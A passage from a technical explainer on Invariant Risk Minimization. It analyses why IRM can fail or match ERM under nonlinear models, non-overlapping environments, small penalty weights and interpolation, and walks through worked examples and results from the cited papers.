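Replacing the scalar test with the original constraint would remove the extra solutions but would not always yield the best predictor. Kamath and colleagues give a second example, in which two predictors are invariant in every environment, including those outside the training data, and IRM selects the one with the higher worst-case risk. This can happen because an invariant predictor's outputs mean the same thing in every environment, but its loss can still vary between them.

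A variation on the coloured digits shows how. Suppose that the digit predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in every environment, and that some images also carry a stamp indicating one of the two labels. When present, the stamp is correct 95% of the time. It appears on 90% of images in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% at test. How often the digit and the stamp are both wrong on the same image also differs between environments, so that no predictor that combines them is invariant.

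Two useful predictors then satisfy the constraint. One outputs ±0.8 according to the digit, and the other outputs ±0.9 according to the stamp, or zero if there is no stamp. For both predictors, the expected label given each output is the same in every domain, so both are invariant in the full sense.

| Predictor | Loss with stamps on 90% of images | on 80% | on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
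| Stamp | 0.136 | 0.176 | 0.460 |

IRM selects the stamp predictor because its training loss is lower. Choosing the invariant predictor with the lower loss in its worst training environment would also select the stamp, since 0.176 is below 0.180. The stamp's correlation with the label never reverses, but the stamp predictor's test loss is more than twice the digit predictor's because most images no longer have a stamp.

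## What can go wrong with nonlinear models?

The two-bit model has only four possible inputs, and all of them occur in training. A neural network that classifies photographs will receive inputs unlike any in its training data, and it can follow one rule for familiar inputs and another for the rest. A linear model can't do this because it applies the same weights to every input, so a few training environments can sometimes determine how it behaves in all environments.

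Arjovsky and colleagues proved no guarantee for nonlinear representations in 2019. They hoped to show that each training environment removes one degree of freedom from the set of acceptable models, as in the linear case, but they could not find a nonlinear version of "general position" and prove that it almost always holds. In his thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), Arjovsky stated a theorem that assumes such a condition. If a model has q parameters and its representation has p dimensions, more than q/p training environments are enough for invariance to extend to all environments. Arjovsky calls this result "mostly illustrative", and the number of environments it requires is unrealistic. The network that Choe and colleagues trained on Colored MNIST has 166,657 parameters and a single output, so the theorem would require more environments than the dataset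 has images.

Another theorem in the thesis helps explain why two environments can be enough for Colored MNIST. It applies to a label with a hidden cause that takes finitely many values (the digit) and a binary effect whose flip rate varies (the colour). The image can be any invertible function of the two. For almost every pair of training flip rates, the lowest-loss representation among those that satisfy IRM's constraint recovers the cause and discards the effect, however flexible the network is. The thesis also claims that every representation satisfying the constraint discards the effect, but this is slightly too strong, because a representation that keeps only whether digit and colour agree also satisfies the constraint. The theorem concerns the original constraint, not the weaker scalar test, so it is consistent with the failures of scalar IRM at α = 0.1.

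*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states more broadly that IRM recovers the causal features whenever the environments are diverse enough, without requiring a linear representation. However, its proof relies partly on the 2019 paper, whose guarantee covers only linear models.

### A predictor with two rules

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a negative result for the nonlinear case. They keep their Gaussian model, in which the spurious features have mean yμ_e in environment e, but let the input be any one-to-one function of the features. In the simplest version, every spurious feature has variance 1.

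The construction uses a property of high-dimensional data. With d_s spurious features, most examples lie at a distance of about √d_s from their mean. For 1,000 features the typical distance is 31.6, and it varies by only about 0.7 between examples. A ball around the mean with a slightly larger radius therefore contains nearly all the data. Rosenfeld and colleagues place balls of radius √(ε d_s), where ε is greater than 1, around both μ_e and −μ_e for every training environment, to cover both labels. They then define a predictor with two rules:

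- Inside the balls, the representation keeps only the invariant features, so the output is that of the best invariant predictor.
- Outside the balls, it keeps all the features, and the output is that of ERM.

The theorem makes four claims about this predictor:

1. Its penalty in training is tiny. It is at most proportional to p², multiplied by a factor that depends on d_s, ε and the average squared length of the training means, where p = exp(−d_s × min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8).
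2. It matches the best invariant predictor on at least a fraction 1 − p of the training data.
3. If the test environment's spurious mean is at least (√ε + δ)√d_s away from every μ_e and −μ_e, it matches ERM on at least a fraction 1 − q of the test data. With E training environments, q = 2E exp(−δ²)/(δ√π).
4. If the test mean also reverses the training means strongly enough, the predictor's error rate is above 0.975 − q.

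The fourth claim requires the test mean to be the negative of a weighted sum of the training means, and to be large enough for the spurious features to outweigh the invariant ones. It also assumes that ERM's weights on the spurious features work reasonably well in every training environment.

For 1,000 spurious features and ε = 2, the balls have a radius of 44.7 and p is exp(−125), or about 5 × 10⁻⁵⁵. We would need around 2 × 10⁵⁴ training examples to expect one outside the balls. On any real dataset, the two-rule predictor and the invariant predictor would have the same loss and the same penalty, so collecting more data or increasing λ would not separate them.

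With exact averages there is a difference, but it can favour the wrong predictor. Using ERM's rule on the rare examples outside the balls lowers the loss in proportion to their share of the data, while the penalty is proportional to the square of that share. By a rough estimate, λ would have to be at least 10⁵⁰ for the penalty to outweigh the reduction in loss.

Adding environments helps nonlinear models much less than linear ones. With two training environments and δ = 2, q is about 0.02 and the test mean must be at least 108 away from the centre of every ball. With 1,001 environments, enough to rule out 1,000 spurious features in the linear case with equal variances, a distance of 144 gives the same q. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that the training environments would have to roughly cover the space of possible environments, in which case ERM should do just as well.

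### Which reversals does this explain?

One example has two training environments and 1,000 spurious features. In the first environment, features 1 to 500 have mean 2y and the rest have mean 0. In the second, features 1 to 500 have mean 0 and the rest have mean 2y. One invariant feature, with mean y and variance 1, allows 84.1% accuracy by itself. ERM gives every spurious feature a weight of 2.

| Test environment | Mean of features 1–500 | Mean of features 501–1,000 | Typical distance to nearest centre | Accuracy of two-rule predictor | Accuracy of ERM |
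|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First environment reversed | −2y | 0 | 31.6 | 84.1% | about 0% |
| Both groups reversed | −2y | −2y | 54.8 | about 0% | about 0% |

In the first row, the test data fall inside the balls, whose radius is 44.7. An exact reversal gives the examples labelled +1 the same spurious features as the old examples labelled −1, which a ball already covers. The two-rule predictor therefore ignores the spurious features and does much better than ERM. It fails only in the second row, where the combination of features is new as well as reversed. The test mean there is only 44.7 from the nearest centre, so the 108 in the theorem is more than is needed.

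(With only two environments, IRM would accept ERM's linear solution here anyway. More environments would rule that solution out, but the two-rule predictor would still fail in the second row unless one of the new balls covered the test data.)

The theorem also proves only that such a predictor exists, not that gradient descent would find it. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to several alternatives to IRM, and note that the last three claims don't involve the training objective. The same objection therefore applies to any method that evaluates a model only by its outputs on the training data. There is some reason to worry about IRMv1 in particular, because its training usually starts as ERM. The network first learns to use the spurious features everywhere, and the penalty then discourages this only where there are training data. Its behaviour elsewhere will depend on its architecture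 and training, which the theorem does not address.

The theorem also does not explain failures on Colored MNIST. Both colours occur in training with both groups of digits, and the test environment only changes the proportions. Digit and colour agree on 67.5% of training images and 30% of test images. The test images therefore contain no unfamiliar colour for which the network could switch to another rule. The theorem fits better when the test data contain something new, such as cows photographed on snow by a camera that gives every picture a blue tint.

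Kamath and colleagues point out that the example relies on training environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them. In the example above, a typical point from one environment is 70.7 from the nearest centre in the other, far outside that environment's balls.

### Environments that do not overlap

IRM's constraint compares only representations that occur in more than one environment, so a watermark can let a network use a different rule in each. In the two-bit model, suppose every image from the environment with β = 0.1 has a watermark and no image from the environment with β = 0.2 does. A network can then keep the digit, the colour and the watermark in its representation, and output the correct expected label for each environment.

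| Predictor | Summed training loss | Penalty | Loss at β = 0.9, no watermark | Loss at β = 0.9, with watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rule for each environment | 0.424 | 0 | 0.834 | 1.181 |
| Digit only | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The separate rules satisfy both the original constraint and the scalar test, and they have the lowest possible training loss. IRM therefore selects them, as ERM would. No value of λ changes this, because both predictors have zero penalty.

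Overlap matters less for linear models, which cannot switch rules in this way. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) notes that the general-position condition in the 2019 linear theorem only rules out collinear environments, and that variables with a bounded range can satisfy it.

### A dataset that reveals the environment

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, argue that networks can escape IRM's constraint without an explicit watermark. If one label is much more common in one environment than in another, knowing the environment helps to predict the label. A representation that encoded only the environment would take a different value in each, so there would be no shared value at which the constraint could compare environments.

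Their dataset, Colored MNIST Plus, has three colours and 25% label noise:

| Environment | Share of images labelled 1 | Colour of images labelled 1 | Colour of images labelled 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 90% | usually green | usually red |
| Training 2 | 10% | usually blue | usually red |
| Test | 50% | 80% red | 80% green or blue |

In training, the usual colour has probability ρ and the other two share the remainder equally. Knowing the environment would allow 90% accuracy in training, compared with 75% from using the digit. At test time, the network could only estimate the environment from the colour. Guo and colleagues calculate that a classifier working this way would be right 35% of the time.

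They argue that the original Colored MNIST hides this problem because its two training environments are so similar. In the two-bit model, the best guess of an image's training environment, based on whether digit and colour agree, is right only 52.5% of the time. On the new dataset with ρ = 0.9, colour alone identifies the training environment 88% of the time.

Guo and colleagues trained a small convolutional network and chose among models by validation loss in the training environments. IRMv1's accuracy dropped sharply once ρ rose above 0.75. They also built a series of datasets between the original Colored MNIST and the new one, and IRMv1's accuracy fell gradually from the original to the new.

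Their proposed fix adds a second penalty, which pushes the representations of images with the same label to follow the same distribution in both environments. A representation that encodes the environment would violate this. They tried two versions. One measures the difference between the distributions with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The other is adversarial: a second network learns to identify the environment from the representation and the label, while the first learns to prevent it. These are the average test accuracies over ten runs:

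| Method | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.85 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.2% | 27.8% | 24.6% |
| IRMv1 | 58.0% | 50.6% | 49.3% |
| MMD matching alone | 23.0% | 25.2% | 24.2% |
| Adversarial matching alone | 30.4% | 29.5% | 25.5% |
| IRMv1 with MMD matching | 67.1% | 58.5% | 49.0% |
| IRMv1 with adversarial matching | 70.2% | 63.9% | 49.3% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.1% | 73.5% | 73.6% |

Combining the two penalties helps considerably at ρ = 0.8 and 0.85 but not at all at 0.9, where the correlations are strongest.

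A lack of overlap probably does not explain these results. Every colour occurs in both training environments, so a representation based on colour can be compared across them. At ρ = 0.9, a green image has label 1 with probability 0.99 in the first environment and 0.1 in the second, which violates the constraint. The digit's relationship to the label cannot be invariant either. If each group of digits had its usual label 75% of the time in every environment, between 25% and 75% of the images would be labelled 1, but the actual shares are 90% and 10%.

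Guo and colleagues also balanced the two labels within each environment, so that the environment no longer helped predict the label, and IRMv1 still failed. A simpler explanation for the failure in this version is that red has the same relationship to the label in both training environments. In each, a share ρ of the images labelled 0 are red, as are (1 − ρ)/2 of those labelled 1. Once the labels are balanced, a classifier that checks only whether an image is red satisfies IRM's constraint exactly. With ρ = 0.9, it is right 92.5% of the time in training and 20% at test. Nothing in the training environments shows that this correlation is spurious, so IRM's constraint does not exclude it. Matching the distributions cannot remove it either, because among images with the same label, red is equally common in both environments. This may be why the fix gains nothing at ρ = 0.9.

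### When does invariance extend to new environments?

Kamath and colleagues study families of environments in which a parameter θ determines the whole distribution of inputs and labels, as β does in the two-bit model. They ask when a predictor that is invariant for all the training values of θ is also invariant for every other value.

Even if the distribution changes continuously with θ, a predictor that is invariant across the training environments can fail in others. In one counterexample, as θ rises from 0 to ¼, the digit's flip rate α stays at 0.1 while colour's flip rate β rises from 0 to 0.3. After that, β stays at 0.3 and α rises towards 1. A learner that sees all of the infinitely many environments with θ below ¼ would find the digit-only predictor 0.8 X₁ to be invariant. But beyond θ = ¼, the digit's correlation with the label weakens and eventually reverses. The predictor's loss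 is 0.18 in training and 1.46 when α reaches 0.9.

A stronger condition, analyticity, prevents this. A function is analytic if it equals a convergent power series near every point. Its values on any short interval then determine it everywhere. Kamath and colleagues assume that there are finitely many inputs and labels, that θ ranges over a connected open set, and that the probability of each input with each label is an analytic function of θ. Under these assumptions, for almost any two training environments, a predictor that satisfies the original constraint in both also satisfies it throughout the family.

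The proof relies on the fact that a finite set of inputs can be grouped in only finitely many ways. For each group, the expected label is either constant across the family of environments or differs between the two environments in almost every pair. Two environments are therefore almost always enough to identify every group that is not invariant.

For the scalar test, there are infinitely many predictors to rule out, and the proof needs far more training environments, such as every value of θ in some interval. The original constraint has the same requirement when there are infinitely many possible inputs. Kamath and colleagues do not know whether finitely many environments could be enough in that case.

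Analyticity also guarantees a kind of overlap between environments. If an input's probability is an analytic function of θ, it is either zero in every environment or positive in almost all of them. For example, a watermark could not be common in half of the environments and absent from the rest.

The Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues has this kind of overlap, since every input has a positive density in every environment. Their result does not contradict the analytic one, because the two-rule predictor's penalty is tiny but not exactly zero. In practice, though, no one could detect the difference from a dataset.

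Demanding exact invariance from finite data can also make scalar IRM fail, because small sampling errors can change which predictor it selects. Kamath and colleagues consider three environments with α = 0.25 and β = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, for which scalar IRM finds the digit-only predictor. When they change each flip rate by at most 0.005 to imitate sampling error, scalar IRM instead selects the predictor that always outputs zero.

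### Recovering the hidden features first

Another approach is to first reconstruct the hidden features from the input, then choose which ones to use. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a guarantee for one such method. They assume that the same one-to-one function turns hidden features into inputs in every environment, apart from some noise. They also assume that, given the label and the environment, the hidden features follow a distribution from the exponential family, a broad class that includes the Gaussians.

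Lu and colleagues' method first recovers the hidden features using a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each input into a few variables and reconstructs the input from them. It can recover the features only up to their order and a simple transformation of each one. The method then uses statistical tests to identify the direct causes of the label, based on the fact that two causes become more dependent on each other once their common effect is known. Finally, it trains a classifier on those causes alone. Lu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, this classifier has the lowest possible worst-case risk across all environments.

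The guarantee still requires many environments. Each hidden feature has at least two parameters that can vary, and there must be more distinct combinations of label and environment than there are parameters in total. With ten hidden features and two labels, that means at least 21 combinations, so at least 11 environments.

Lu and colleagues tested the method on a nonlinear version of the example in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. A random neural network turned X₁ and X₂ into ten observed variables. The noise in X₂ had a standard deviation of 0.2 or 2 in training and 100 at test, so the spurious correlation almost vanished but did not reverse. The mean squared error at test was 28.2 for their method, 149.6 for IRM and 220.8 for ERM. But Y had a variance of 1, so a model that always predicted zero would have had an error of about 1.

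## When does IRM give the same answer as ERM?

In many of the experiments above, IRM and ERM performed about equally well. Both got about 10% accuracy on the reversed Colored MNIST environment in DomainBed when validation used only training environments, and both failed in simulations with too few environments. The two methods agree whenever IRMv1's penalty is negligible at the ERM solution. This happens if λ is small, if the training environments are nearly alike, or if the model fits its training data almost perfectly. It also happens if the ERM solution is already invariant, which is the only case where the agreement can be harmless.

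### A small penalty weight

As λ rises from zero, IRMv1's solution moves away from ERM's only gradually. The table gives the predictor that minimises the IRMv1 objective in the two-bit model with Colored MNIST's flip rates. As before, a is the output for a digit that points to +1 when the colour agrees, and b is the output when it disagrees.

| Penalty weight λ | a | b | Accuracy at β = 0.9 | Loss at β = 0.9 |
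|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.889 | −0.308 | 10% | 0.985 |
| 10 | 0.90 | −0.18 | 10% | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 75% | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 75% | 0.44 |
| No limit (scalar IRM) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% | 0.375 |

Until λ reaches about 40, b is negative, so the sign of the output follows colour. IRMv1 therefore makes the same yes-or-no prediction as ERM for every image and gets 90% of them wrong after the reversal. The penalty improves the loss a little but leaves accuracy unchanged.

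Validation on the training environments favours such a small λ, so it is easy to end up with one. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) also chose λ by validation on training data in the coloured-digit experiments of *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*. They avoided the problem by considering only four values between 10,000 and 100,000, all too large to bring IRM close to ERM.

### Training environments that are too alike

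As in the variations on Colored MNIST, the penalty on the ERM solution is proportional to the square of the gap between the training flip rates. If the rates average 0.15 and differ by g, the summed penalty is about 0.36g².

| Gap between the flip rates | Penalty on the ERM solution | λ at which digit-only beats the ERM solution | λ at which the best predictor's sign follows the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
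| 0.1 | 0.0036 | 87 | 40 |
| 0.05 | 0.0009 | 350 | 160 |
| 0.02 | 0.00014 | 2,200 | 1,000 |
| 0 | 0 | never | never |

A value of λ that works well for one pair of hospitals could therefore have almost no effect for a more similar pair. The amount of data also matters more when the gap is small, because sampling error does not shrink with the gap. With simple squaring, penalising the ERM predictor more than the digit-only one requires a batch of 28 examples per environment at a gap of 0.1, and about 660 at a gap of 0.02.

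*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* uses a regression problem to test the effect of similarity. Five variables cause Y, and Y causes five others. The environments differ in the standard deviation of the causes and of the noise in the effects. An invariant model would give each cause a weight of 1 and each effect a weight of 0.

| Standard deviations in the two environments | IRMv1's mean squared error in the causes' weights | In the effects' weights |
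|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.42 | 0.69 |

Adding environments did not help if they covered a narrow range. The error in the effects' weights was 0.41 with three environments between 0.1 and 1, and 0.57 with five between 0.1 and 0.5. The comparison does not include ERM, so it shows that IRMv1 gets worse as environments become more alike, but not that it reaches the ERM solution.

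### A training loss close to zero

The same paper proves that a model with a low enough training loss always has a small penalty, whichever features it uses. To see why, take a fixed model and let R(w) be its loss in one environment when we multiply every output by w. Let g be the slope of R at w = 1, and suppose that the slope changes by at most L for each unit change in w. Now move w by g/L in the direction that lowers the loss. At a constant slope the loss would fall by g²/L, and the change in slope can cancel at most half of this, so

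R(1 − g/L) ≤ R(1) − g²/(2L).

The loss on the left cannot be negative. Therefore

g² ≤ 2L × R(1),

which means that the penalty in each environment is at most 2L times the loss there.

When the loss is half the squared error, L is the average squared output, which is close to 1 for a model whose outputs are close to ±1. A loss of 0.001 then limits the penalty to about 0.002. The bound is loose when labels are noisy. For the ERM solution in the two-bit model at β = 0.1, the bound is 0.19, about a hundred times the actual penalty.

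With logistic loss, the penalty can shrink faster than the bound requires. An example's margin, y f(x), is positive when the prediction is right and grows with the model's confidence. If every example has margin m, the derivative is −m/(1 + exp(m)).

| Margin of every example | Loss | Penalty | Penalty times 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.001 | 11 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.0000002 | 0.002 |

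A network that classifies every training example correctly can satisfy IRMv1 by becoming more confident, without changing the features it uses. Doubling the network's outputs makes the penalty negligible even at λ = 10,000.

On Colored MNIST, no rule based on the digit's class and the colour can reach a loss near zero, because a quarter of the labels disagree with the digit. But a large network can memorise the labels of individual images and so interpolate, or fit the training data perfectly. Suppose a network outputs the correct label for every training image, but outputs ±1 according to colour alone on every new image. Its penalty on the training images is zero. On new images from the same two environments, the derivatives in the penalty are 0.2 and 0.4, and their squares sum to a penalty of 0.2. The penalty could therefore detect the network's reliance on colour only if it were computed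 on images that the network has not memorised.

A large network does not always behave like this. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* reports that ResNet-18, an image network with 11.7 million parameters, reached 64.7% test accuracy on Colored MNIST with IRMv1, against 30.9% with ERM. A network with 0.3 million parameters did about as well with IRMv1, at 65.7%. The experiment used λ = 1,000,000 and chose settings using data from the test environment. The training penalty was close to zero over the last 50 passes through the data. The paper interprets this as overfitting, since its own modified penalties gave up to 68.1% accuracy. However, the low penalty alone does not show overfitting, because a perfect digit-only predictor would also have a penalty close to zero.

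### Why a perfect fit brings in spurious features

In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove that interpolation can rule out invariance for linear classifiers. In their model, an input with label y is Gaussian with mean y(μ_c + θμ_s). The core signal μ_c is the same in every environment, while θ, which lies between −1 and 1, sets the strength of the spurious signal μ_s. A negative θ reverses the spurious signal. The learner receives data from two environments, the first with θ = 1, and we judge its classifier by the highest error rate over all values of θ.

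For suitable signal strengths and noise, and enough dimensions, three statements hold, each with a probability of at least 99%:

- A method that does not interpolate finds a classifier whose highest error rate is below any target chosen in advance.
- A simple average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, separates the training data with a clear margin.
- Any classifier that a learner computes from the training data, and that separates them by more than a small fixed margin, has an error rate of at least 50% for some θ.

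The third statement also requires that θ in the second environment is not too negative, and the limit depends on the margin and the sample sizes. So a second environment with a strong reversal could sometimes prevent the failure.

An invariant classifier that fits the training data exists in this model, because μ_c alone separates the two labels. But many other classifiers fit equally well, and the learner has no reliable way to identify the invariant one.

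Those other classifiers use μ_s as a result of fitting the training examples. In high dimensions, each example consists mostly of its own random noise, which is almost perpendicular to the noise in any other example. A classifier that fits the data behaves like a weighted sum of the training examples, and it can classify an example with a clear margin only by giving that example some weight. Every example from the first environment also adds some of μ_s to the sum. A learner that gave these examples little total weight could avoid μ_s, but it would no longer fit them.

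In the simulation by Wald and colleagues, the first environment has 800 examples with θ = 1, and the second has 100 examples with θ = 0. The spurious signal is twice as long as the core one. The 100 examples contain no spurious signal, so an ideal learner could concentrate on them. But a classifier that weights all 900 examples equally responds about 3.6 times as strongly to the spurious signal as to the core one (2² × 800/900), so it does worse than chance when θ is below about −0.28.

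One experiment compared ERM with IRMv1 and four other methods meant to produce invariance, using data of increasing dimension. In low dimensions, the highest error rate of the invariance methods was clearly lower than that of ERM. Above about 100 dimensions, the invariance methods began to fit the training data perfectly and lost this advantage, and IRMv1's results became almost identical to ERM's.

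Another proof in the same paper helps to explain why IRMv1 is so close to ERM. If a linear classifier can separate the data, and we add a small penalty on the size of its weights, IRMv1 and ERM with logistic loss both approach the maximum-margin classifier as the weight penalty shrinks to zero. The maximum-margin classifier has the largest possible smallest margin relative to the size of its weights. Both the logistic loss and the invariance penalty depend mostly on the examples with the smallest margins, so both are lowest for the classifier that increases those margins fastest as its weights grow. The proof covers the minimum of the objective but not gradient descent, although IRMv1 came very close to the maximum-margin classifier in the simulation.

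Wald and colleagues looked for the same effect on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. Their classifier used between 50 and 2,500 random combinations of features from a pretrained network and was trained on 4,795 images. They added a fairness penalty meant to equalise the rate of missed waterbirds across the two backgrounds. The penalty reduced the difference until the classifier had about 1,000 features and began to interpolate, but had no effect after that. The experiment did not use IRMv1, so it is evidence about training penalties in general.

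Their remedy is to impose invariance on held-out data, with a model too small to memorise them:

1. Split the data from each environment in half, and fit a separate classifier to the first half from each. These classifiers may interpolate.
2. Combine the two classifiers with just two weights, v₁ and v₂. Choose the weights that do best on the held-out halves, provided that examples labelled +1 get the same average score in both environments.

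With enough data, this condition makes v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ equal zero. Suppose θ is 1 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. The weights −0.5 and 1 then cancel the spurious signal and leave half of the core signal. This works because the two classifiers learned the spurious feature to different degrees. If θ were the same in both environments, cancelling the spurious signal would also cancel the core signal.

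On Waterbirds, adding the fairness penalty in the second stage reduced the difference in missed waterbirds by about 20% on average, regardless of the number of features. (This version used all the training data in both stages.)

### A label that depends on the input in the same way everywhere

With a sufficiently flexible model, IRM and ERM also give the same answer when the expected label given the full input is the same in every environment. Statisticians call this covariate shift, where the environments differ in how common each input is but not in how the label depends on the input. ERM learns the expected label for each input, which is optimal in every environment. This solution satisfies IRM's constraint, so its penalty is zero, and it has the lowest possible loss. IRM therefore selects it too, at any λ.

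Ahuja and colleagues compare how much data the two methods need in this case. Suppose the learner chooses among H candidate predictors. It wants a loss within ν of the best one, with a probability of failure of at most δ. Let B be the largest possible loss and G the largest possible derivative on one example, and let IRM accept any predictor with a penalty below ε. These numbers of examples are sufficient:

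ERM: (8B²/ν²) × ln(2H/δ)

IRM: the larger of (8B²/ν²) × ln(4H/δ) and (16G⁴/ε²) × ln(2/δ)

The last expression does not depend on H, so with enough candidates the other expression determines IRM's requirement. For a million candidates and δ = 0.05, IRM's requirement is then only 4% higher than ERM's.

IRM and ERM give different answers if the label affects a spurious feature or shares a hidden cause with it. For linear and polynomial models, Ahuja and colleagues prove that IRM's weights come within √ε of the invariant ones with (16G⁴/ε²) × ln(2H/δ) examples, given enough environments that vary sufficiently. Halving this distance takes 16 times as many examples, because ε must be divided by four. ERM would keep using the spurious feature even with unlimited data.

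They tested both predictions on the original Colored MNIST and three new variants. In each, the colour parameter is 0.1 and 0.2 in training and 0.9 in testing.

- In the covariate-shift version, the label is the digit's class, without noise. A random selection of coloured images makes colour agree with the label 90% and 80% of the time in training and 10% at test.
- In the confounded version, colour depends on the label noise instead of the label. One colour usually marks the images whose labels the noise has reversed, and at test it usually marks the others.
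- The hybrid version colours 80% of images by the original rule and 20% by the confounded one.

These are the error rates on the reversed environment, averaged over ten runs:

| Version | Method | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | 60,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | ERM | 47.3% | 15.8% | 8.2% |
| Covariate shift | IRMv1 | 42.8% | 14.8% | 9.6% |
| Original | ERM | 78.0% | 74.7% | 72.0% |
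| Original | IRMv1 | 77.1% | 60.4% | 32.8% |
| Confounded | ERM | 65.2% | 66.9% | 67.6% |
| Confounded | IRMv1 | 65.6% | 59.3% | 44.9% |
| Hybrid | ERM | 65.4% | 62.1% | 59.7% |
| Hybrid | IRMv1 | 67.0% | 51.5% | 32.8% |

Under covariate shift, neither method is consistently better. Both do badly with 1,000 examples, even though an ideal predictor would ignore colour. A network trained on few images does not recognise digits reliably, so colour still helps it during training. More data largely solves this problem for both methods, but it does not solve it for ERM in the other versions.

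With 1,000 examples, IRMv1 is also close to ERM on the other three versions, even though λ is at least 10,000. This is probably because the network, which has 390 units in each hidden layer, can memorise all 1,000 images. If so, the penalty becomes small for the reason given above.

We can turn the confounded version into the two-bit model by replacing colour with a rule that predicts the digit's class and reverses the prediction whenever the colour suggests that the noise reversed the label. This rule is right 90% and 80% of the time in the two training domains and 10% at test, and its mistakes are independent of the digit-only predictor's. It therefore plays the role that colour played before, so with unlimited data IRM would again select the digit-only predictor. IRMv1's higher error must come from training on a limited sample, perhaps because the network has to learn how digit and colour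 combine. Ahuja and colleagues also suggest that this kind of correlation may take more data to remove.

IRM and ERM can also agree when the spurious correlation biases ERM only slightly and there is enough data. In one regression experiment, a hidden cause created such a correlation. With 50 examples, IRMv1 estimated the weights much better than ERM, with a squared error of 0.59 against 1.48. With 2,000 examples, both had an error of 0.07.

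Like Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, Ahuja and colleagues suspect that most of the DomainBed datasets are close to this case. People labelled most of the images, and they would probably label a given image the same way in every environment.

### Labels that the invariant features fully determine

*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* argues that most datasets labelled by people have an even stronger property: the invariant features contain all the information about the label. Someone who labels a photograph of a cow looks at the animal and ignores the grass. (A very blurred photograph might be an exception, because the person may have to guess from the background.) In the original Colored MNIST, by contrast, colour carries information about the label that the digit lacks.

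In the two-bit model with α = 0, the digit always gives the right label. A classifier that predicts the sign of pX₁ + qX₂ then makes no mistakes if p is greater than |q|, because the digit always outweighs the colour. If the loss is the share of mistakes, no classifier does better in any environment, so every classifier of this kind satisfies IRM's constraint. ERM accepts the same classifiers, and adding environments does not exclude any.

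A reversal alone does no harm here. With p = 1 and q = 0.9, the classifier is still right every time at β = 0.9. But if the test images have more vivid colours, so that X₂ is ±2 instead of ±1, colour outweighs the digit whenever the two conflict. The classifier is then wrong on 10% of images at β = 0.1 and on 90% at β = 0.9.

The paper proves a general result for linear classifiers, assuming that a gap separates the two classes in the invariant features and that these features stay within the range seen in training. If every combination of features in the test data also occurs in training, ERM and IRM both reach the lowest possible error. If the spurious features can leave their training range, both fail. If the invariant features can also leave their training range, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee success, because several boundaries between the classes fit the training data equally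 well.

Gradient descent moves towards the better classifiers in the two-bit example, but very slowly. If colour agrees with the label 90% of the time on average, the paper's bound for ERM with an exponential loss implies that the ratio of q to p is at least 0.85/ln(1 + t) after training time t. Lowering the ratio to 0.1 takes at least about 4,800 units of time, and lowering it to 0.05 takes at least 23 million.

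The small linear test problems give some support to this account. In the cows-and-camels problem, where the animal features determine the label, IRMv1's error stayed at about 45% when the number of environments rose from three to six. In the small-invariant-margin problem, where the invariant features do not determine the label, the same increase lowered the error from 48% to 14%. The paper's remedy, an extra penalty on the variance of the outputs, addresses problems like cows-and-camels.

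### The opposite failure: a constant output

If λ is very large, IRMv1 can instead stop predicting anything. This happened to scalar IRM in an example where Kamath and colleagues slightly changed the flip rates of three environments to imitate sampling error.

The digit's altered flip rates are 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251, so its correlations with the label are 0.51, 0.49 and 0.498. For the predictor aX₁, the derivative is zero in an environment only if a is zero or equals the correlation in that environment. Because these correlations differ, the derivative is zero in all three environments only if a is zero.

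The predictor 0.5 X₁ has a summed penalty of about 0.00005. Its summed loss is 1.13, compared with 1.5 for a predictor that always outputs zero, so the zero predictor has the lower objective when λ exceeds about 7,300. A predictor that also uses colour slightly can have a smaller penalty, which raises this threshold but does not remove it. Kamath and colleagues find that the altered flip rates make little difference while λ is small. As λ grows, IRMv1 switches abruptly to the zero predictor.

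With only the first two of these environments, a useful predictor would still pass, with outputs of about 0.32 when digit and colour agree and 0.48 when they conflict. Each environment adds one equation, but the predictor has only two outputs to adjust, so the third environment leaves more equations than outputs. More environments can therefore make the collapse more likely if λ is too large for the sample.

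Chance differences between correlations shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, and the penalty squares them. The value of λ at which the collapse occurs should therefore grow roughly in proportion to the number of examples. Kamath and colleagues suggest that raising λ at a suitable rate as the sample grows may lead to the right predictor. Ahuja and colleagues avoid the collapse in their analysis by allowing any penalty below ε instead of requiring it to be zero.

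A large network can adjust far more than two outputs, so it can also reach zero penalty by memorising its training data. Whether it memorises or collapses probably depends on the training schedule. A large λ from the start holds the outputs near zero, whereas a long initial period of ERM gives the network time to fit individual examples.

The collapse is easy to notice because the model gets only about half of its training examples right. But a model that has returned to the ERM solution has high training and validation accuracy, so the problem may not show until the correlation reverses.

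## How has IRM fared on reversals outside Colored MNIST?

Much of the evidence comes from text, where the spurious feature is a word or a name instead of a colour. The broadest text comparison, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, covers three datasets and three ways a misleading feature, or shortcut, can arise. Its test data completely reverse the shortcut.

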